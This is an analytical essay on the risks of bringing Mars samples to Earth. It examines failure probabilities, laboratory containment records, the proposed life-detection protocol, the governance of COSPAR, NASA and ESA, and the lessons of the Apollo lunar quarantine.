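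It usually makes sense to find out what breaks the equipment. Venkatapathy and colleagues recommend testing heat shields on the ground until they fail, to measure the margin between the conditions that cause failure and those of a real flight. A small number of these tests gives engineers useful information, but they still have to calculate how often flight conditions could be worse than expected.

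### When the analysis is wrong

A risk assessment gives the chance of a release if the assessment is sound. It might contain a mistake or leave out a way of failing, and the overall probability has to include that possibility:

P(release) = P(release | sound) × P(sound) + P(release | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the analysis says one in a million, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is seriously flawed, and the chance of a release in that case is one in 100. Then:

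10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The total is 11 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed. If engineers improved the design until the calculated figure was one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 100,000. They would do better to spend the money on independent reviews, or on containment that still has a good chance of working if the analysis is wrong.

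Nobody can measure the two invented figures, and someone could reasonably pick smaller ones. But to keep the second term below one in a million, they would have to believe either that the chance of a serious flaw in the analysis was under one in 10,000, or that the mission would usually be very safe even if the analysis were flawed. That is a lot of confidence for an unprecedented design. NASA (2023) listed capture in Mars orbit and sterilisation and containment in space among the mission's many firsts.

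According to Venkatapathy and colleagues, an analysis of successful flights put the reliability of the Space Shuttle's heat shield at 0.999999, the same figure as the goal for Mars samples. The analysis didn't consider a heat shield that was already damaged. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after debris had struck its heat shield during launch, and all seven astronauts died. The calculation may have been right for an undamaged shield, but engineers also needed to account for damage.

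Uncrewed vehicles have a better record. Venkatapathy and colleagues knew of no robotic mission that had failed because of its heat shield. But most vehicles carried no instruments to measure how close their heat shields came to failing, and data from the Galileo probe, which entered Jupiter's atmosphere, showed that part of its shield had nearly worn through. Ground tests for the mission that took the Curiosity rover to Mars revealed a weakness in the planned heat shield, and the engineers switched to another material.

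Even 20 sample capsules returned without a fault would only show, by the 3/n rule, that the failure rate was probably below 15%. Earlier sample capsules also used parachutes, so their landings are weak evidence about a capsule that hits the ground at 145 kilometres an hour.

The heat shield on NASA's Orion capsule, which carries astronauts, was allowed a one in 5,600 chance of losing the crew on a flight to the International Space Station and one in 2,100 on a flight to the Moon. The Mars heat shield was allowed one failure in four million, a limit about 700 times stricter than Orion's for the station. A simple capsule might be that reliable, but nobody has flown anything often enough to know.

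### What "verified" can mean

When a failure rate is too low to observe, such as one in a million, engineers have to verify something they can measure instead. The Viking missions to Mars in the 1970s are an early example. Seasly and Benardini (2022) explain in *Adopting an Objectives-Driven Assurance Case Approach* that the chance of contaminating Viking's life-detection instruments had to stay below one in a million. NASA turned this into an instruction to bake the instruments in dry nitrogen at 120°C for 54 hours. Technicians could check the temperature and time but not the probability, which rested on what biologists knew about how heat kills microbes.

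The same applies to a Mars return. Controllers could confirm that a motor tightened a lid, the lamps ran for the planned hours and the orbiter was on course. These indirect checks would show that the mission was in the state the analysis assumed, but the claim about probability would still depend on the analysis. The European Science Foundation has similar doubts about sterility tests, because a dish with no growth doesn't prove that every microbe is dead.

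Seasly and Benardini recommend a safety case, which NASA calls an assurance case, for goals that engineers can't verify directly. The engineers divide a main claim, such as that the return is safe enough, into smaller claims. They support each one with evidence and explain why the evidence is sufficient. Seasly and Benardini compare this to a patent application, in which an examiner decides whether to accept the claims.

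The mission's own engineers chose this approach because, as Clement explains, they recognised that they could not apply a probability limit with high certainty to every phase. They proposed three standards instead:

- **Stray particles:** where analysis alone could settle the matter, they would aim for a chance of release of about 10⁻⁸, to leave a large margin for uncertainty.
- **Physical containment:** the vessels would have to survive selected extreme landings, so unlikely that their probability was about 10⁻⁶.
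- **Everything else:** where physical limits or the weight of the equipment ruled out both of these, they would use the best available technology.

The margin for stray particles is a sensible way to allow for errors in the inputs. If the team's estimate were wrong by a factor of 50, the result would still meet the one-in-a-million limit. The margin would not help if the team had overlooked a path for the dust. Testing against extreme landings is more convincing because engineers can build a vessel and drop it, but they still have to estimate how unlikely those landings are, and they might not have chosen the worst ones.

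The last standard doesn't give a number, so nobody can add the three and compare the total with the limit. Reviewers would have to judge whether the argument was good enough. That seems more honest to me than a total that includes a guess, but it also makes it easier for a team to persuade itself that it has met the limit. Seasly and Benardini rely on independent reviewers to guard against this, though they point out that reviewers will almost always know less about the system than its builders.

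The two agencies also agreed that each would apply its own standards to the equipment it supplied. ESA would have to show that its orbiter met the one-in-a-million requirement, while NASA could make a safety case for the containment system it carried. Someone would still have had to decide whether the spacecraft as a whole was safe enough to send back to Earth.

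## Containing and testing the samples in a laboratory on Earth

The samples would still need to be contained after the capsule landed. They could stay sealed during the flight, but scientists in the laboratory would have to take the cores out of their tubes, cut them and move pieces between instruments, perhaps for many years.

### A clean room inside the strictest kind of laboratory

The World Health Organization sorts pathogens into four risk groups. Those in Group 1 are unlikely to make people or animals ill. Those in Group 4, such as the Ebola virus, usually cause serious disease, spread readily between individuals and usually have no effective treatment. The European Science Foundation recommended putting Mars samples in Group 4 from the start. Laboratories do the same with an unknown germ that kills many of its victims, and move it down a group once they understand it better. The Mars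 samples, though, would be in Group 4 only because nobody knows what is in them.

Group 4 pathogens belong in a biosafety level 4 laboratory, the highest level. The rooms are airtight and kept at a lower air pressure than outside, so any leak draws air in. Filters clean the exhaust air. Staff work through gloves built into sealed cabinets, or wear full-body suits with their own air supply and shower in disinfectant before taking them off. There were 38 such laboratories in the world in 2010 and 2011, including ten in the United States and 14 in Europe, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

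Air leaking into a laboratory does no harm to Ebola samples, but it would bring Earth's microbes and organic molecules to the Mars samples. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, expect the samples to contain no more than about 40 parts per million of organic carbon, so a little contamination from Earth could swamp it. Clean rooms keep contamination out with higher pressure inside, but containment needs lower pressure inside.

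A double-walled isolator is one way to contain the samples while protecting them from contamination. It is a sealed box with pumps that keep the gap between its walls at a lower pressure than either the inside of the box or the room. Anything that leaks through either wall enters the gap, and the pumps draw it out through filters.

McDonnell and colleagues propose that scientists treat any genetic sequence that matches nothing in their databases as potentially hazardous until they can show otherwise. An obscure microbe from the laboratory's plumbing, or one carried from Earth to Mars and back, could therefore keep harmless rock in containment.

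### Whether the limit covers the building

Read literally, Europe's 100-year limit still applies in the laboratory, but it is less clear that it was meant to. The European Science Foundation listed an escape during transport or from the laboratory as one of four main ways Martian material could get out, and described a sample return mission as lasting "from design to curation". Both suggest that the limit was meant to cover the laboratory.

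On the other hand, the foundation presented the number under the heading "Implication for design" and defended it as something engineers can calculate from design data and mission conditions. ESA had not asked it to consider human factors, but, judging from past failures to contain pathogens, it thought the most likely cause of a release was human error or a deliberate act after the samples had reached the laboratory. If the limit does cover the building, it includes what the foundation considered the most likely cause of a release, even though that was outside the foundation's task.

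Liability for a leak from the laboratory is also uncertain. Under the 1971 Liability Convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage on Earth "caused by the space object", even if it was not at fault. The foundation doubted that this rule would cover a laboratory leak, although it thought the leak would still violate the Outer Space Treaty.

Spread evenly over the whole period, the limit allows:

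10⁻⁶ ÷ 100 years = 10⁻⁸ a year

This has to cover the orbiter as well as the laboratory. If the laboratory and the journey to it were allotted only 10⁻⁷, as in early Mars studies, their share would be one in a billion a year.

Numbers this small would affect the choice of site. The foundation quotes a 6% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more on the San Gregorio Fault, near San Francisco, within 30 years. That is about 0.2% a year. A laboratory beside the fault would use up the entire 10⁻⁸ unless the chance of such an earthquake breaking its containment were below one in 200,000:

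10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.002 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

Emptying the building sooner would make the standard easier to meet. If scientists tested or sterilised everything within ten years, the same total probability of release would allow 10⁻⁷ a year over that period.

### How often laboratories lose control of pathogens

Laboratories' actual records are far worse than this. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape* gives 639 reports of releases to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else. The country had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2008, plus the ten at level 4. If all of them had operated throughout the seven years, the rate of infections would be:

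11 ÷ (1,372 × 7) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ per laboratory per year

This is about one in 900, or roughly 100,000 times the yearly average that the limit allows. The estimate is crude because some of those laboratories probably held nothing they would have had to report, and leaving them out would raise the rate.

Level 4 laboratories should do better, but there is too little data to say how much. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the SARS virus escaped in Singapore, Taiwan and China in the early 2000s, and the Taiwanese case came from a level 4 laboratory. Suppose that this was the only escape from such a laboratory between 2000 and 2021, and that there were 38 of them throughout:

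1 ÷ (38 × 22) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³ per laboratory per year

One escape is weak evidence of how often escapes happen. If the true rate were 40 times lower, about three in 100,000 a year, the chance of seeing at least one escape would still have been 2.5%. But even that lower rate is 3,000 times the allowance.

Laboratories have probably had more accidents than are known. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* says that all lists of accidental exposures are incomplete, partly because they depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* says that infections with Group 4 pathogens seem to be very rare, but also that the scientific reports are limited.

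Small yearly risks also add up over time and across many laboratories. A laboratory with a 0.12% chance of an escape each year would have about an 11% chance of at least one escape in a century. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, there were more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016.

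There is good reason to expect fewer accidents with Mars samples than with pathogens. Microbiologists grow pathogens in enormous numbers, inject animals with them and handle needles, while a Mars laboratory would hold less than a kilogram of rock that probably contains nothing alive. *Biorisk Management* attributes 69.3% of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 to workers' procedural errors. Robots in sealed isolators might prevent many of these errors, though people would still have to repair the robots.

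The release limit is much harder to meet than a limit on infections. Accident records include only what somebody noticed, often because a person fell ill. A grain of lifeless dust on a technician's sleeve would break the European rule and leave no record. Anyone claiming a release risk of 10⁻⁸ a year would have to argue that the new laboratory was thousands of times better than existing ones, and could not use those laboratories' records to prove it.

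### What modellers can do with a known germ

The draft risk assessment for Boston University's laboratory takes up where the accident records stop, with one undetected infection. Its SARS results are more informative beside those for three other pathogens. Each figure in this table is the percentage of simulations in which the event occurred:

| Pathogen | At least 1 member of the public infected | At least 100 infected | At least 10 deaths |
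|---|---|---|---|
| SARS virus | 38% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| 1918 influenza virus | 62% | 28% | 5.6% |
| Ebola virus | 62% | 0.03% | 12% |
| Plague bacterium | 57% | under 0.001% | 3.5% |

In the simulations, Ebola and the 1918 influenza were equally likely to infect at least one member of the public, but influenza was about 900 times as likely to infect 100 people. Ebola was twice as likely as influenza to kill ten people. Every simulation used the same city, so the differences come from the organisms and from how well doctors can treat or isolate the people who catch them. The same mistake can therefore do vastly different amounts of harm depending on the pathogen, and the harm from a Martian organism could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

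With a known germ, modellers can combine these percentages with the chance of the first infection. If a laboratory working on the 1918 virus had one undetected infection in a thousand years, the chance of an outbreak of at least 100 people would be:

0.001 × 0.28 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year

Regulators could compare this with the value of the research, or ask what a better quarantine rule would save. The simulations already assume that the authorities respond with vaccines, drugs and isolation. There would be no vaccine for a Martian organism, and the foundation was not sure that existing disinfectants would work.

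### From quarantine workshops to a three-step protocol

Scientists can reduce the danger from the laboratory by finding out what the samples contain. In 1997, NASA held a workshop at its Ames Research Center on how to contain the material, look for organisms in it, and test whether it threatened life on Earth, according to the *MSHP Workshop 1 Report*. That report comes from a later series of NASA workshops, which led to a draft protocol in 2002.

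In 2023 and 2024 a team from NASA, ESA, universities and industry revised this work. McDonnell and colleagues published the team's proposal in *Applied and Environmental Microbiology* in May 2026, and say that NASA and ESA are considering it. The team defined a biological hazard as a biologically active Martian agent of organic origin that could substantially harm any part of Earth's biosphere if it escaped. This definition includes a microbe that makes people ill or one that drives out a native species by taking over its place in an ecosystem. It excludes fossils because they can't reproduce.

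The first step is to measure how much the rock varies within each tube and between tubes. Statisticians need these measurements to decide how many small pieces scientists have to test.

**Step 2** is to list the organic molecules in those pieces and compare them with what chemistry would produce without life. Life on Earth builds its large molecules from a small set of parts. Nearly all its proteins, for example, use the same twenty amino acids. Lifeless chemistry tends to produce a wider and more even mixture. A sample with an oddly narrow selection of molecules would be suspicious, even if the molecules were unlike any in Earth's organisms. The test assumes Martian life is carbon-based, but not that it uses DNA.

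**Step 3** begins only if scientists find evidence of life in Step 2. They would first ask whether the evidence is ancient or recent. Radiation and oxidising soil on Mars break down proteins and DNA quickly in geological terms, so long intact chains would suggest something that was alive recently. Short fragments and molecules that have lost their reactive parts would suggest a fossil. To find out whether the evidence came from Mars or Earth, scientists would then compare it with records of the microbes in the rooms where engineers built the rover, and with control materials that collect stray contamination. If the comparison were inconclusive, they would sequence the molecules.

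The team advised against the usual method of copying DNA many times before reading it, because copying would also multiply any contamination and works only on molecules like ours.

A sample with signs of recent Martian life would go into "hold and review" and stay contained while scientists planned further tests. COSPAR requires a sample to stay contained if it holds something that is not from Earth and can replicate. The team could not find a definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry was alive and able to reproduce, so the protocol in effect drops the replication condition and treats any recent Martian biology as a possible hazard.

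The new protocol is stricter than COSPAR's wording in that respect, but looser on hazard testing. The 1997 workshop treated hazard testing separately, and COSPAR asks for both life detection and biohazard testing before anyone distributes an unsterilised sample. Under the new protocol, a rock with no sign of life could leave containment without any organism from Earth being exposed to it. The team's approach has some logic, because a hazard test covers only the species that scientists choose, and a clean result in mice doesn't show that a sample is safe for plankton. But planetary protection officials would have to decide whether a chemical survey can count as a biohazard test.

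### How clean results become a probability

Each tube holds roughly 10 to 25 grams, and any material used up in safety tests is lost to research. McDonnell and colleagues aim to use little but give no figure. They would use Bayesian statistics, in which scientists start with a probability and revise it as results come in. Their statistical model was unpublished when the proposal appeared, so the following is only a simple illustration of how such a model works.

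Let b be the probability, before any testing, that a tube contains recent Martian life. Let d be the share of pieces in which the tests would reveal it, if it is there. Suppose the tests never give a false alarm. If scientists test n pieces and find nothing, then:

P(life | n clean pieces) = b(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [b(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − b]

Suppose the initial probability of life, b, is 1%, and the chance that each piece would reveal it if present, d, is 10%. After 30 clean pieces, the probability of life would drop from one in 100 to about one in 2,300. To reach one in a million, scientists would need 88 clean pieces in all. At a tenth of a gram each, these would weigh 8.8 grams, which is most of a small core. If the life were rarer and only 1% of pieces would reveal it, they would need about 920 pieces, or 92 grams, several times what any tube holds. Cutting the rock more finely would give them more pieces,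 but each would be less likely to contain any life.

Scientists could do better than this by testing the most promising pieces first, such as those with the most organic carbon, and some tests leave the rock intact. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at one in 10,000 would reach about one in 236,000 after the same 30 pieces. McDonnell and colleagues describe the surface where the rover collects its samples as dry, cold, oxidising and heavily irradiated, and unlikely to support life today. That is a reason to start low, but nobody has data that would show how low.

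The sensitivity of the instruments also sets a limit. McDonnell and colleagues cite a study which suggests that instruments would need to detect as little as half a picogram (half a trillionth of a gram) of DNA in a gram of rock. The DNA in one *E. coli* cell weighs about 0.005 picograms, so this amounts to:

0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100 cells per gram

A gram of sample containing 50 dormant cells could pass such a test, though one living cell might be enough to start a population. The broader survey of organic molecules doesn't depend on DNA, but it would also need enough material to detect.

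### Whether any test can show that nothing is there

In 2009 the National Research Council advised treating the samples as potentially hazardous "until proven otherwise". Nobody could ever meet that condition if it were taken literally. McDonnell and colleagues say they could not propose any practical test or series of tests that would rule out extraterrestrial microbes.

The protocol replaces the question of whether anything is alive with the question of whether the chemistry looks like the work of living things. That is easier to answer, but an organism could be of a kind that the tests can't recognise. More testing does nothing about this, for the same reason that a fourth seal doesn't help against a fault that breaks all the seals. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Martian life, if present, is invisible to every instrument in the laboratory. With the same starting probability of 1%, the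 probability of life can't fall much below:

0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is one in 2,000, however many clean pieces scientists test. To lower it, they would need a different kind of instrument or a reason to think the starting probability was too high.

If a Martian microbe closely resembled life on Earth, scientists might also mistake it for contamination and release the sample. McDonnell and colleagues accept that life on the two planets might share an origin or use very similar molecules. Such a microbe would be the most likely to cope with conditions on Earth, since it would share our biochemistry.

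### Letting the samples out

Under the rule in *Abiotic background*, a companion paper on the same protocol, samples can leave containment only if scientists find them safe or sterilise them. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, support "assured containment" for all unsterilised Martian material until scientists better understand how likely the samples are to contain unidentified microorganisms.

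McDonnell and colleagues would keep every unsterilised sample contained until the results reached a statistical threshold for the absence of a hazard. They don't say what the threshold should be. Its value matters a great deal, because the people who approve the distribution of an unsterilised sample are deliberately doing what the rest of the system exists to prevent. With a 1% chance of life in the samples, a mission that just met the release limit would have at most this chance of accidentally releasing a living organism:

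10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

If officials then distributed unsterilised rock with a one in 2,000 chance of containing life, the chance of letting an organism out would be 50,000 times higher. This comparison overstates the danger a little, because a fragment in a research institute's sealed vial hasn't escaped into the environment, and most organisms that did escape would probably die. But the decision to release samples could still account for more of the total risk than the flight and the building combined.

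Engineers could meet the release limit without considering biology, but the exit rule depends on it. Whoever sets the exit threshold has to decide what chance of a living organism in the samples is acceptable, using a starting probability that experts can only guess at. A strict threshold might also be impossible to reach without using up the samples.

Sterilising the pieces before they leave avoids most of this problem but destroys some of the evidence that scientists want. Scientists could keep part of each core in containment and install extra instruments there for the measurements that sterilisation would spoil, but this would require a larger and more expensive building. McDonnell and colleagues list procedures for moving samples out of high containment, including ways to sterilise them, among the remaining work. If the tests left important questions open, they would have a panel of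 experts decide what to do next.

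## Who can stop a return, and what happened with Apollo

The agencies that run a mission and the governments that supervise them can refuse a sample return, but no international body can. As a result, the people who judge whether a return is safe enough often work for the organisation that wants the samples. NASA was in that position in 1969, when it brought rocks and astronauts back from the Moon under a quarantine that leaked.

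### A voluntary policy

COSPAR's policy is binding only where a government or an agency adopts it. ESA requires its missions to comply, and NASA has written its own rules. A country that did neither could depart from the policy without breaking any law, as long as it still met the Outer Space Treaty.

When COSPAR (2024) rewrote the policy, it called the text voluntary so that nobody could describe it as mandatory for meeting Article IX, and it replaced "requirements" with "guidelines". COSPAR (2021) had said the Moon "must" be protected from back contamination, but the newer versions use "should". Even the "absolute" ban on a destructive impact is legally a recommendation.

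The rewrite also changed who receives the evidence. COSPAR now recommends that whoever flies a mission give the body that authorises it "a reasoned argument" that the mission meets the objectives of planetary protection. COSPAR still asks to see the mission's plan before launch and its calculations within six months after launch. Within a year of the mission's end, it also asks for a report on which parts of the other world the mission may have contaminated. That last request does not cover Earth. According to the editorial on the rewrite, the new chapter on reporting was meant to "limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator" and to avoid concerns about COSPAR holding confidential information.

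COSPAR's panel will review a particular mission if a state asks it to, but it has no power to insist. The policy says that a spacecraft with a compromised container "should not be allowed" to return, but it doesn't say who would forbid it.

A voluntary policy can still work. Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026) describe the guidelines as "globally supported" in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*, although they are members of the panel that maintains them. The panel's members in 2025 included staff of NASA, ESA and the Chinese, Japanese and Indian space agencies. Agencies are probably more willing to follow rules their own people helped write. The drawback is that the agencies that will have to pay for compliance employ some of the people who decide how strict the rules are.

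Other governments have little recourse. Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that expects another's planned activity to interfere harmfully with the exploration of space may ask for consultations, but the other state doesn't have to stop. The clause is about interference with space activities, so it isn't clear that it covers a danger to life on Earth.

### Who has to agree at NASA and ESA

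Until 2021, NASA's rules defined the role of only one official in this process, the planetary protection officer. *NASA's Revised Planetary Protection Policy and Implementation* (Seasly, 2022), a presentation by the agency's deputy planetary protection officer, explains how the 2021 rules spread responsibility more widely. The head of the directorate that runs the mission assigns its category and pays for compliance. The planetary protection officer advises the project and verifies its work. For a restricted return, the head of NASA's safety office must agree to the main documents, on the planetary protection officer's recommendation, and must consult the agency's chief engineer and chief medical officer.

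One person wants the mission to fly and another signs off on its safety, but both answer to NASA's administrator. A project can also ask for relief from a requirement under the procedure NASA uses for its general safety rules.

ESA's director general gives the planetary protection officer a mandate to check that missions comply. According to Stoll, the officer set up the Planetary Protection Re-Entry Safety Review Panel to help. When the panel examined the Mars orbiter in 2023, it checked the design against the standard and also asked for an update of the 2012 study behind the standard. The limit did not change after the update, but it was useful that reviewers could question it. However, the panel reports its findings to the ESA officer who set it up.

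COSPAR's guidelines for restricted returns don't list the moments at which somebody must approve the next step. The agencies chose these themselves. NASA's rules require reviews before the return to Earth, before entry and before samples leave containment, and a report before launch. Together with ESA's three planned reviews, they give four decisions:

| Decision | Agency with a review or report | What happens if the answer is no |
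|---|---|---|
| Launch from Earth | NASA and ESA | The spacecraft stays on the ground |
| Start of the journey home | NASA and ESA | The samples stay at Mars |
| Release of the capsule for entry | NASA and ESA | The orbiter flies past Earth |
| Distribution of unsterilised samples | NASA | The samples stay in the laboratory |

A refusal at any of the first three decision points keeps Martian material away from Earth, but by the fourth it has already arrived. Refusing is hardest at the third, because officials would be abandoning a mission that had cost billions of dollars and nearly succeeded.

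They might also have to do it on weak evidence. Suppose the chance that the container has leaked is one in a million, that a sensor always detects a leak, and that it also gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. If the alarm goes off, the chance of a real leak is:

10⁻⁶ ÷ (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻³

So 999 in 1,000 alarms would be false, but after an alarm the chance of a leak would still be about 1,000 times the limit. COSPAR says that a team should abandon samples it can't sterilise if the containment "is thought to be compromised". People would disagree about whether a 0.1% chance meets that description. With the capsule days from Earth, the officials with the most to lose would have a strong reason to blame the sensor. A project could avoid some of these problems by agreeing before launch which readings would make it give up the samples, and by carrying a second sensor of a different kind.

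### What the public and the courts can do

In the United States, people outside NASA have one formal way to take part in the decision. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before a major project that could significantly affect the environment, and to consider public comments on a draft. Walker's criticism of the laboratory filters was about the draft that NASA published for Mars samples in 2022.

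The act governs how an agency makes a decision but doesn't require it to choose the safest option. If NASA ignored a serious danger, a judge could make it redo the analysis, which might delay the mission. The judge couldn't stop the mission on the grounds that a one-in-a-million chance of release was too high. The process is still valuable because the agency has to put its assumptions in writing, where critics can find errors. People in other countries would share the risk but have no comparable right to make the US government weigh their own governments' objections.

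### The Apollo quarantine

NASA's quarantine for the Apollo missions was the only large attempt to keep possible extraterrestrial microbes out of Earth's environment. In 1960 the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that lunar microbes might contaminate the Earth. In 1962 Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth, according to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), a history of the laboratory that NASA built in response.

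Other parts of the government had to push NASA into accepting responsibility. According to a timeline published by the National Academies, a meeting between NASA and the Public Health Service on 31 July 1965 recommended building the laboratory only if NASA took responsibility for containing the astronauts, and everything that came back with them, behind biological barriers. The meeting also recognised that the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior had responsibilities, and both later worked with NASA through an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which helped set the quarantine rules. Departments with no stake in reaching the Moon therefore had a formal role, but the current rules for Mars samples don't guarantee them one.

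The Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston had to protect the Moon rocks from Earth's microbes and protect Earth from anything in the rocks. It cost roughly $100 million to develop and build, according to Syfy, though Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* gives only "tens of millions of dollars". NASA told the public that its precautions would protect the planet.

Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969. The astronauts were supposed to remain isolated from then until three weeks after they had left the Moon, but first they had to get out of the capsule. A navy swimmer opened the hatch, passed in isolation suits and closed it again. The astronauts put on the suits, opened the hatch again and climbed into a raft. A helicopter took them to the aircraft carrier Hornet, where they entered a sealed trailer and President Nixon congratulated them through its window. They then travelled to Houston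 in the trailer.

The cabin contained lunar dust, and its air could mix with the air over the ocean whenever the hatch was open. Under Europe's current standard for Mars, releasing even one particle is a failure, so Apollo 11 would almost certainly have failed before the astronauts reached the ship. Keeping them inside the capsule as it rolled in the sea would have contained the dust better, but it would have endangered them.

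### What went wrong in the laboratory

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, reconstructed the Apollo quarantine from archives and concluded that it would probably have failed if the Moon had had microbes (Degroot 2023, in the history journal *Isis*). CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* quotes him as saying that the microbes "would likely have escaped".

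His evidence includes NASA's own inspections and tests. Deccan Herald reports that these showed that glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) and autoclaves (which sterilise equipment with pressurised steam) cracked, leaked or flooded. If a glove box leaks, dust can get out, and if an autoclave floods or cracks, unsterilised material can leave the laboratory as waste.

In the weeks after the crew's return, 24 workers came into contact with lunar material that the laboratory was supposed to contain, and NASA quarantined them too. IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* describes one incident in which five technicians were exposed to Moon dust while handling film that the crew had brought back and that staff had not yet sterilised with gas.

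Quarantining the workers was the right response and probably reduced the danger. But it could work only if somebody noticed the exposure and any disease became apparent within the quarantine period. It would also have done nothing about organisms in wastewater or the sea.

Officials seem to have understood these limits. According to Deccan Herald, they had concluded before the landing that anyone could at most slow the release of lunar microbes until scientists found a countermeasure. This aim was more modest than preventing a release and reasonable for a crewed mission, but NASA didn't explain it to the public. Degroot writes that the containment failures were also "largely hidden".

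None of the astronauts or workers fell ill from lunar microbes. NASA also quarantined the crews of Apollo 12 and Apollo 14, then dropped the quarantine in 1971 because it had found no sign of life in anything from the Moon. That was a sound reason to stop. But Degroot, quoted by Syfy, says the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". The astronauts' good health doesn't show that the barriers worked, because lifeless dust would have infected nobody even if it had escaped.

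NASA's decision to fly can be defended on the judgement that a release would probably do no harm, but that judgement doesn't support the claim that the quarantine would hold. NASA's scientists thought lunar life very unlikely, and they were correct. An imperfect barrier against a very improbable danger can still be worth having. Degroot's claim is about escape, and an organism that reached the Pacific would still have had to survive there. Most would probably have died.

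### How a deadline weakened the standard

The autoclaves are the clearest evidence that Apollo's schedule affected safety. Degroot, in a passage that IFLScience quotes, writes that tests had revealed critical problems with them for almost a year and that federal officials had repeatedly warned they "urgently needed fixing". There wasn't enough time to prepare them before the crew, capsule, film and samples arrived.

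The inspectors found the faults in time to act on them, but no one was both able and willing to delay the launch until engineers had repaired the equipment. President Kennedy had set the end of the decade as the deadline for a landing, and the United States wanted to get there before the Soviet Union, so a few faulty autoclaves were unlikely to delay the mission.

After the launch, nobody could have enforced the rules by refusing a return, because the three men on board had a limited supply of air and any president would have brought them home. The launch was the last real chance to insist on a working laboratory, and it came before the crew had collected any lunar material.

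A robotic Mars mission doesn't have this problem, at least in principle. An orbiter could wait at Mars while builders finished the laboratory, though its equipment would age and the planets line up for an efficient journey home only about every 26 months. Seasly lists the containment facility's readiness among the matters a NASA project must address before its samples reach Earth. That is a sensible lesson to draw from Apollo, whether or not Apollo prompted the requirement. The rule would be stronger if it applied before the orbiter left Mars, since a team would have little time to fix an autoclave once the capsule was on its way.

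If NASA and China came to see sample return as a race, time pressure could again tempt officials to put off fixing a known fault. A numerical limit gives them some protection, because a safety officer can cite it when refusing to proceed. But it only works if the calculation reflects the actual condition of the equipment. A team that assumed its autoclaves worked as designed could report a risk of release far below the limit even if the autoclaves were faulty.

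### How far the comparison with Mars goes

The lunar laboratory leaked, but that does not mean a Mars laboratory will. The most obvious difference is that a robotic mission has no crew, so nobody would open the capsule at sea or breathe the dust on board. The Apollo astronauts walked back into the cabin with dust on their suits, whereas the Mars samples would stay inside sealed tubes and at least two containers until they reached a laboratory.

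Biologists now have decades of experience with pathogens such as the Ebola virus, in laboratories that the designers of the 1960s did not have as models. Scientific American reports that Spry, a planetary protection specialist, wants a facility with biosafety level 4 capability, and quotes an expert who doesn't want to revive the Apollo protocol "exactly". National Geographic quotes Michael Calaway, a NASA contractor who works on storing samples, saying the new designs use "containment inside of containment". A leak in the inner barrier would then release dust into another enclosed space, though a single fault could still breach both barriers.

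People have less experience keeping samples both clean and contained. According to National Geographic, NASA keeps its Moon rocks in clean rooms that aren't designed to contain microbes, since the rocks are known to be harmless. Staff who have spent their careers with those rocks would have to learn from people who work with pathogens, whose habits are the opposite.

The Apollo figures also don't provide a failure rate for a new laboratory. Twenty-four exposures in a few weeks can't be compared directly with the eleven infections that American laboratories reported over seven years, because an exposure is not an infection and many exposures in ordinary laboratories go unreported. Apollo does give a reason to worry most about the first weeks of operation. The Houston laboratory was a new design with new staff, and its samples arrived right away. A Mars laboratory would start the same way unless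 its staff practised for a long time with harmless rock and its managers could postpone the real samples if the practice went badly.

### The probability rules of 2026

In late September 2026, both COSPAR and NASA moved towards limits based on probability. On 29 September, after a year of consultation, COSPAR's panel endorsed its one-in-10,000 option for protecting Mars, according to Cowing.

On the same day, Cowing (2026) published an order by NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. The order commits NASA to "immediately initiate a return" to a limit of one in 10,000 per mission while the agency reviews its requirements. Isaacman wants fewer detailed rules about how many microbes a spacecraft may carry, and more calculation of how microbes would come off it, where they would travel and whether they would survive. He argues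 this would let NASA explore faster and prepare to send people to Mars. Missions that look for life in particular places would keep the existing requirements.

The order doesn't loosen the limit on bringing Martian material to Earth. Isaacman defines the one-in-10,000 figure as the chance of exposing another world to life from Earth that could survive and multiply there. He doesn't mention returned samples, containment or a risk to Earth's environment. The order leaves the much stricter figure in NASA's technical standard unchanged, along with Europe's requirement.

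Isaacman's account of the figure's origin resembles the history of one in a million. He says that COSPAR chose one in 10,000 in the 1960s because it was the limit of what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve. A limit set that way reflects the equipment of the time and gives no reason to think the remaining risk was small enough. He also says that NASA aims "to further reduce this threshold". Taken literally, that would make the limit stricter, which is an odd aim for an order meant to make exploration easier. He may mean that NASA wants to reduce the burden of the rules, but he doesn't say so in the text.

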